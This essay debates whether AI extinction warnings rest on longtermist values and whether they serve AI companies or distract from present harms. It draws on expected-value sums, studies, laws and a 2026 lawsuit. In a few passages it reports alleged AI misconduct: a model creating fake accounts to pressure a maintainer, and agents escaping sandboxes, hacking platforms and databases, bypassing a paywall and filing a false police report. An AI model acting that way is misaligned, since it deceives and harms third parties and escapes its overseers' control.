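Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a vaccine will protect him, but recommends it mainly to protect other people. He has no complaint if he would get the same injection either way. If she chose a vaccine that was slightly worse for him but better for everyone else, he would want to know her reasons. Similarly, whether the near-term message misleads anyone depends on whether longtermists and people who care only about the living would choose the same projects.

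### A disaster that kills 99%

Derek Parfit's comparison is the clearest test. With eight billion people alive, a disaster that killed 99% of them would cause 7.92 billion deaths, and extinction would cause only about 1% more. If 10^30 people might live in the future, and the survivors of the lesser disaster would rebuild, extinction is more than 10^20 times worse.

Imagine two projects that cost the same. One lowers the chance of the 99% disaster by two in a thousand, and the other lowers the chance of extinction by one in a thousand. The expected number of lives saved among people now living is:

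0.002 × 7.92 billion ≈ 15.8 million for the project against the 99% disaster

0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million for the project against extinction

Anyone who counts only the living should choose the project against the 99% disaster, by nearly two to one. A longtermist should usually choose the project against extinction. The exception is when the survivors would probably never recover, because the lesser disaster then costs the future almost as much. Writing *r* for the chance that they never recover, the two projects are equally good for the distant future when:

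0.002 × r = 0.001, so r = 50%

Effective altruists disagree about *r*. Under Barnes's post, the commenter titotal saw no reason why humanity would not "simply pick itself up and recover". Another commenter replied that a few thousand people scattered in remote places would stay vulnerable to other dangers for a long time. Arepo thought the movement "far too sanguine" about recovery. If Arepo is right, longtermists should worry about lesser catastrophes nearly as much as everyone else does.

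Many longtermists do not seem to act on that view. A commenter on a later forum post, *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, expected far more deaths from disasters that kill between 10% and 99% of people than from those that kill more. Someone who cared only about the living would therefore put most of their effort into preventing disasters short of extinction. The post's author accepted that longtermism clearly matters to how Open Philanthropy ranks existential risks against lesser catastrophes. Townsend said that Giving What We Can would happily recommend projects "that only make sense from a longtermist perspective" within its new category. A donor who gave because of the danger in the next few decades could unknowingly fund such a project.

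Kosoy, who works on the same danger as the longtermists, wrote that a disaster that killed 99.99% of people would be about as bad by her standards as extinction, since she, her children and everyone she knows would still die. Longtermists give extinction special weight over a slightly smaller disaster, so her view counts against the claim that the same commitments lie behind everyone's work on AI.

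The old longtermist commitments still affect decisions about pandemics, shelters and nuclear war, but they matter less for AI. One of Alexander's commenters thought the longtermist's special interest in "the last person" made more sense for pandemics than for AI, because a virus that killed almost everyone would run out of people to infect before it reached the last villages, while a machine trying to kill everyone could go on looking for survivors.

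### How long to wait for AI

The two groups can still disagree about AI, mainly over delay. Another of Alexander's commenters imagined an AI that would almost certainly be wonderful but had a one in a trillion chance of killing everyone. Waiting a hundred years would lower that chance to one in a quadrillion. A longtermist would wait, but people who cared only about themselves and their contemporaries would switch it on at once, because nearly all of them would die during the wait. The same commenter called such tiny probabilities nonsense, but the disagreement doesn't depend on them.

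Suppose a ten-year delay lowers the chance that AI kills everyone from 10% to 9%. In expectation, that saves 80 million of the people now alive. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so about 600 million would die during the delay. If safe AI would have prevented more than about 90 million of those deaths, roughly one in seven, the delay causes more deaths among people now alive than it prevents. If the delay lowers the chance to 5% instead, it saves 400 million people, and safe AI would have to prevent about three quarters of the 600 million deaths to outweigh that. A longtermist would accept a delay of far more than ten years for even the one-point reduction.

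The near-term case therefore supports short delays easily and long ones only if they remove a lot of danger. The cap on computing power that Larsen and Dean proposed in 2026 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Even if AI would otherwise have prevented every death in that year, the delay would be worthwhile for people alive today if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points. Someone who wants a 50-year pause for the same reduction must be relying on future generations, or on a feeling that the end of humanity is bad beyond the number of deaths. Many people who are not longtermists feel this way. One of Kosoy's own reasons was that humanity would have no future, regardless of how many people might have lived in it.

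### The price of saving a life

A commenter on *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, who had made calculations with Carl Shulman, an influential thinker in the movement, argued on cost grounds that work on existential risk is a priority only for people who count future generations. Their more optimistic figures implied that reducing existential risk would save one person alive today for about $9,000 in expectation. Spending the same money on malaria prevention would save about two.

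Somebody else replied that even a pessimist should get a much better price. If a project as expensive as the wartime atomic bomb programme, some $26 billion in today's money, lowered the risk by only one percentage point, the cost per life would be:

$26,000,000,000 ÷ 80,000,000 = $325

That is less than a tenth of what it costs to save a life through the best malaria charities. The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly 30 because the commenters assumed the same money would have different effects, and the first commenter conceded that little evidence exists to guide such estimates. A donor who cares only about people alive today should give to AI safety if they believe the $325 estimate, and buy mosquito nets if they believe the $9,000 one. A foundation that accepted the $9,000 estimate and funded AI safety anyway would show that concern for future people was setting its priorities,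 whatever it called its fund.

Governments, however, don't normally choose between AI safety and malaria. American regulators value a statistical life at more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. A price of $9,000 is far below that, and so is one a hundred times higher. This largely reconciles Yglesias and Lifland, who disagreed about whether the argument depends on counting future people. The near-term case can justify a law or a public research programme more easily than moving a charitable fund away from poor people who are dying now.

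### Where a belief comes from

Gebru and Torres's argument about eugenics and the accusation of rebranding both rely on where an idea came from. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, partly through his studies of heredity. Doctors now use correlation to find out which drugs work, and Galton's beliefs about race do not make their calculations wrong. Similarly, refuting the claim that an AI could escape its makers' control requires evidence about AI, not about Bostrom's hopes for posthuman civilisations.

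An idea's history can still be a reason to check it more carefully. People who already wanted to fund work on extinction had a motive to look for short-term arguments for the same conclusion, and they may have stopped looking once they found some. One of Alexander's commenters called this "suspicious convergence". Starting to count all future generations is an enormous change in a person's values, and it would be odd if it made no difference to what they should do. The sums above suggest that it does affect which disasters to focus on, how long to delay AI and how to compare charities. Where the two groups agree, there is an ordinary explanation, since an AI that killed everyone now alive would also prevent all future generations.

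The best evidence that the agreement is not just a longtermist's rationalisation comes from people who reached the same conclusion without relying on longtermism. Kosoy did so, as did Nanda, who gave priority to people alive now. Their views are not fully independent evidence, because both belonged to the same circles as the longtermists and had read many of the same arguments. But neither was defending a commitment to distant generations, and both could have left AI for another cause if the near-term argument had not convinced them.

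Knowing someone's motives is most useful for predicting what they will do next. If researchers found a reliable way to control advanced AI, Kosoy would presumably consider the problem solved, while a longtermist might turn to the values people then gave their machines or to the welfare of digital minds. Donors will learn little about an organisation's motives from its name, but they could ask its staff to choose between the project against the 99% disaster and the project against extinction, and to explain their choice.

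## Whether extinction warnings served AI companies and crowded out present harms

Critics who accept that the people warning of extinction are sincere can still make two practical charges. One is that the warnings advertise AI and help companies get the rules they want. The other is that they draw attention, money and lawmakers' time away from people whom AI is already hurting. Both charges concern effects, which are easier to check than motives.

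### Criti-hype

Kapoor and Narayanan criticized the pause letter as "criti-hype", a word they borrowed from Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech. In 2021 Vinsel had applied it mostly to people outside the industry, such as writers who believed social media companies' boasts that they could steer people's minds and retold them as warnings. By 2026 critics were applying it to the industry's own staff.

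The occasion was a run of public warnings that September. Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI companies would soon have "superhuman systems that can hack anything". The following week, Bilal Chughtai announced that he had left Google DeepMind, and said that AI could kill everyone and that time to prevent it might be running out (Wright 2026, *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns*). Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%.

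Richard Seymour answered them in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He accepted that Coxon and Hubinger believed what they said, but argued that the warnings sell AI because listeners infer that a machine able to destroy humanity must be worth a huge share of society's resources. He added that the danger gives companies a reason to build the machine, so that conscientious people get there before reckless ones. According to Duran's *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026), Timnit Gebru heard the same "coded message" in the warnings. She said the industry's leaders promise utopia if they control the technology and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

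The history partly supports this, since two of the leading AI companies exist in part because of warnings about AI. Elon Musk and others gave fear of AI as one of their reasons for founding OpenAI in 2015 to compete with Google's DeepMind. Dario Amodei was a vice president at OpenAI before he founded Anthropic.

But a warning is criti-hype only if it exaggerates what the technology can do. A chainsaw's safety leaflet also advertises the saw's power, and nobody calls it a sales trick, because the saw is dangerous. After the mathematical results and hacking incidents of 2026, it is hard to argue that the abilities described in the warnings are invented. Seymour's objection to the claim about goals is stronger. He argued that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that people who believe in the extinction risk treat a regularity in its output as an inner cause that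 can produce further goals.

That is a fair complaint about careless language, but a pattern of behavior can do damage without any inner life behind it, just as a faulty thermostat can burn down a house. Whether Claude Mythos 5 had a goal or merely behaved as if it did, it made fake accounts to pressure a real software maintainer. Seymour's distinction does cast doubt on the further claim that a system that behaves badly in one task goes on to conceal a lasting plan.

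### The Distraction Argument

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, argues on moral grounds that extinction warnings distract from present harms. In a passage quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she lists people whom AI systems already threaten, including low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people. She says that waiting for a danger that also reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that harm to everyone else does not matter until then.

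Supporters of the near-term case can reply that extinction would kill the low-wage workers too, and that nobody has to wait to address present harms. Whittaker's charge still has force if people do wait, which is an empirical question.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstructed the charge from newspaper articles and blog posts and called it the Distraction Argument. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so his employer has a stake in the paper's conclusion. Readers can still check each step of the paper's reasoning.

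The argument starts from the premise that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy, where they argue for regulating themselves.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate their bills on what AI may become.

The remaining premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract people from present harms.

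They agreed that investment had risen sharply. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They saw no evidence that warnings had caused this and offered a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT had prompted both the investment and the worry. They added that the extra money could pay for work on both kinds of harm.

They pointed out that academics, politicians and campaigners had signed the extinction statement as well as executives. Executives get a hearing on any subject because they have money and power. The tobacco and energy industries, for example, dominated debates about their products by playing down the risks.

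Swoboda and colleagues saw little evidence that AI companies used extinction warnings to draw attention away from present harms. When the company's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, that restrictive agreements stopped staff from alerting officials to safety risks. A company that wanted the public to focus on future dangers would be unlikely to stop its staff from describing them. This objection is weaker now, because Sam Altman, Amodei and Musk all spoke publicly of existential risk within about a week in September 2026.

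They noted that Gavin Newsom, California's governor, had signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophes, and that President Biden's executive order on AI had dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. They granted that lawmakers could in theory write rules that apply only to systems above some level of capability, which would not address present harms, but they thought political leaders were not doing so. Newsom has since signed such a law.

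Finally, they doubted that the four effects would amount to distraction even if all were real, because the total amount of attention is not always fixed. Extinction could come about in many ways, and people who study it may also study ordinary misuse. They conceded some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean the training data, which someone worried about extinction may consider useless.

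Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the Distraction Argument was largely unsupported. They were right that critics had mostly asserted the causal links without demonstrating them. But their own case often relied on the absence of evidence, and a few actions by one governor cannot show what California legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### What readers worried about

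The best evidence on public opinion comes from three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk, headlines about its present effects on society, such as bias, or headlines about its benefits. They then asked participants how much various risks worried them.

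People who had read the catastrophic headlines worried more about catastrophe but no less about present harms. The headlines were assigned at random, so they must have caused the difference. Throughout, people were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction. These results are evidence against the claim that doomsday stories make the public forget about discrimination.

The experiments do not settle what happens in institutions, which have limited money and time. A survey respondent can mark "very concerned" beside every item, but a foundation that has $10 million and gives $6 million to research on runaway AI has $4 million left for everything else, and a legislature can hear only so many bills in a session. The experiments also collected answers soon after people read a few headlines, so they cannot show how several years of such headlines affect editors, donors and ministers,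 the people most of the critics were worried about.

### Money and expertise

Some of the funding evidence counts against the charge that extinction warnings crowded out present harms. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme on how AI affects work, education, democracy and the arts. Gebru told The Markup that researchers who uncover harms are "extremely under-resourced", but she said this before the pause letter, so the shortage did not begin with the letter.

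Expertise is harder to count, but a specialist who spends a year testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon is not available that year to audit hiring software. The clearest case of an institution dropping present harms is the UK's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in 2023, at the height of the concern about extinction. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

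The change is what one would expect from the Distraction Argument, except that ministers explained it by citing crime and national security and removed the word "safety" from the name at the same time.

### What lawmakers passed

The American laws most influenced by fear of AI catastrophe are California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. SB 53 applies to developers whose models take more than 10^26 operations to train, roughly 300 times what GPT-3 took. It defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk that such a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents within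 15 days, and it bars them from punishing employees who warn of dangers.

The RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that these developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

Neither law helps people wrongly identified by face-recognition software or workers fired by a program. Over the same period, some bills on those harms succeeded and others failed.

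| Measure | Harm it addresses | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| American Privacy Rights Act | Companies' use of personal data | Stalled in Congress in 2024 |
| California's SB 1047 | Catastrophes caused by the largest models | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| Take It Down Act (federal) | Sexual deepfakes and other intimate images published without consent | President Trump signed it in May 2025 |
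| Colorado's AI Act | Discrimination by automated systems in jobs, housing and lending | Legislators postponed it in 2025, from February to June 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophes caused by the largest models | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| California's "No Robo Bosses" Act | Software that disciplines or fires workers | Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 |
| Illinois's HB 3773 | Discrimination by AI in employment | Took effect in January 2026 |

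The critics' best example comes from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic AI risks, and two weeks later vetoed the "No Robo Bosses" bill on automated management, which he called too broad. But a year earlier he had also vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill on catastrophic risks that would have made developers test their models and take responsibility for preventing disasters. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish and report information, so Newsom may simply prefer rules that cost business little, whichever harm they address.

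Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. That December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, singling out Colorado's ban on discrimination by algorithms. Worry about extinction is unlikely to have distracted him from present harms, since he called it a "hoax" in September 2026, according to the Associated Press. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, by up to 16 months because, it said, the technical standards were not ready.

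The rules on bias, labour and privacy did lose ground, but the politicians who delayed them mostly wanted lighter regulation in general. Distraction could still occur in a subtler way, since a legislator who has voted for SB 53 can tell voters that she has dealt with AI and may feel less pressure to vote for the next bill. Nobody has measured whether that happens.

### The argument in autumn 2026

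Natasha Lennard, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid known harms, whatever the executives really believe. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and schools were starting to ban AI from classrooms.

Events that summer could also explain the timing. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked another AI company and the British institute's test went wrong. Coxon's resignation then put the subject on television. The warnings do not seem to have protected the industry from public anger either. Democrats who want to regulate AI won back control of Congress in November, and Duran saw the result as a crushing blow to Silicon Valley.

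The science writer Philip Ball argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. However, most recent forecasts of AI capabilities erred by being too cautious. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect, Ball called extinction a story that the industry itself had imposed, though Nick Bostrom and others were telling it before OpenAI existed.

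Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, took a position between the camps. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers not to fear extinction within five years and complained that the constant focus on it had made matters worse. But he defended Coxon against people on the right who were trying to discredit him and valued Coxon's account as testimony about what people inside the two companies think.

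Another of the critics' arguments does not depend on warnings diverting attention from present harms. Branko Marcetic suggested in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that people who overstate AI's abilities encourage others to use it in war and health care before it is ready, and make users who don't know the technology more likely to accept its mistakes. It is easy to see how exaggerated sales claims would have these effects. It is less clear that extinction warnings do, since a hospital that took one seriously might buy less AI.

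Gebru's complaint was mainly about liability. On 29 September Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, as Goodman reported in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026). Two days later, on the broadcast that became Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accused the executives of marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying for "self-policing" to avoid being held liable under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

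Voluntary standards fit her description well. Her other argument, about money, is harder to test. On Duran's podcast she said that the companies were amplifying the rhetoric because they were about to sell shares to the public and wanted defence contracts. She then said they were using it as an excuse not to sell shares. If a company's warnings count as marketing whether it goes public or holds back, neither choice can count against the theory. Fortune reported that Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October.

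Other writers on the left drew the opposite lesson from the same executives' warnings. Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), published in Jacobin eight days before the magazine ran Seymour's essay, treated the risks as real and argued that managing them would mean taking on the industry's concentrated power. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, urged readers of The Nation to be afraid and regulate aggressively. The simplest version of this view is the title of a Current Affairs piece, *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*. These writers treat a warning of extinction as an admission and think the people who made it should lose power.

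### The warnings in court

On 12 November four non-profits took that idea to the San Francisco Superior Court. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs point to the companies' acknowledgments that AI could one day destroy humanity. Swenson cites examples of executives speaking candidly about the risks, such as Amodei's estimate in 2025 of a one-in-four chance that things go "really, really badly" and Musk's remark in 2023 that AI could destroy civilisation. Courts generally let lawyers use a party's own statements against it, so an executive who exaggerates the danger to impress investors takes a legal risk.

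The case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices in any industry. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with events that the plaintiffs say have already happened. They allege that hundreds of agents got out of OpenAI's protected environments in July and hacked an outside platform, and that the company did not notice for days. They also allege that other AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, tried to hack a university's digital library, got past a paywall to the State of Georgia's vote counts, and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

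That last incident fits both sides' descriptions. An invented tip to the police is the work of the unreliable system Gebru describes, and an agent that sends one without human instruction is out of its makers' control. The plaintiffs are also doing what she asked for by trying to hold the companies to an existing law, though they rely partly on warnings she considers overblown.

Concern about extinction has evidently not made the plaintiffs Public Citizen and Heat Initiative abandon their older causes, which is evidence against the charge that extinction warnings distract from present harms. Public Citizen announced the case in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), on the same website where it campaigns for privacy laws and against the environmental damage done by data centres. Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online.

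Yet the four also say that the harms threatened by the companies' models have forced them to divert resources from other planned work. They have a legal reason to say so, because California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation may sue under this law if it has spent resources countering the practice it complains of. The claim is still plausible, and it comes close to the critics' point that work on advanced AI displaces other work, though Lennard blames the warnings for this rather than the models.

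### What the warnings cost the companies

If the warnings were purely advertising, they should do the companies little harm. Lennard noted that AI shares had fallen during the September alarm, but investors have many reasons to sell, so a few days of falling prices prove little. Lawsuits are a clearer harm. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down. The companies also face plaintiffs who want them to stop.

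The charge that companies want regulation has two versions, which need opposite evidence to support them. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture". In his version, the worry is that heavy rules favor large companies because small rivals cannot afford to comply. In Gebru's version, the companies want rules so light that they are never held accountable for anything.

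SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not fit the worry about small rivals, because their main duties fall only on the largest developers. They fit Gebru's somewhat better. The RAISE Act's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, and even for a company that only just meets its revenue threshold, that comes to:

$1,000,000 ÷ $500,000,000 = 0.2% of a year's revenue

The companies disagree about whether they want rules like these. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Greg Brockman, its president, was among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to fight state regulation of AI. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and in February 2026 gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Brockman's contribution is hard to explain if OpenAI's warnings were a bid for regulation, but it fits Gebru's view that the company's leaders would rather police themselves.

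Amodei's proposals have become more burdensome for AI companies. In September he asked companies to admit outside evaluators and work with government on safety standards, among other things. McKay (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*, judged that none of his three steps would slow development much by itself. In November he proposed laws that would let governments block risky training and make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next.

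Even so, every leading company would have to wait, so none would lose ground to the others. Both a cartel and a frightened competitor who dared not stop alone would propose that, which makes it hard to tell from the proposal who is making it.

Sacrifices that a company makes alone are more informative. OpenAI made one when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its commitment in February 2026 to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. That November, more than a thousand people, including some who want AI to go faster, signed a statement that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". Its organisers at the Center for AI Safety, who had also organised the extinction statement that Amodei signed in 2023, cited the dropped commitment among their reasons.
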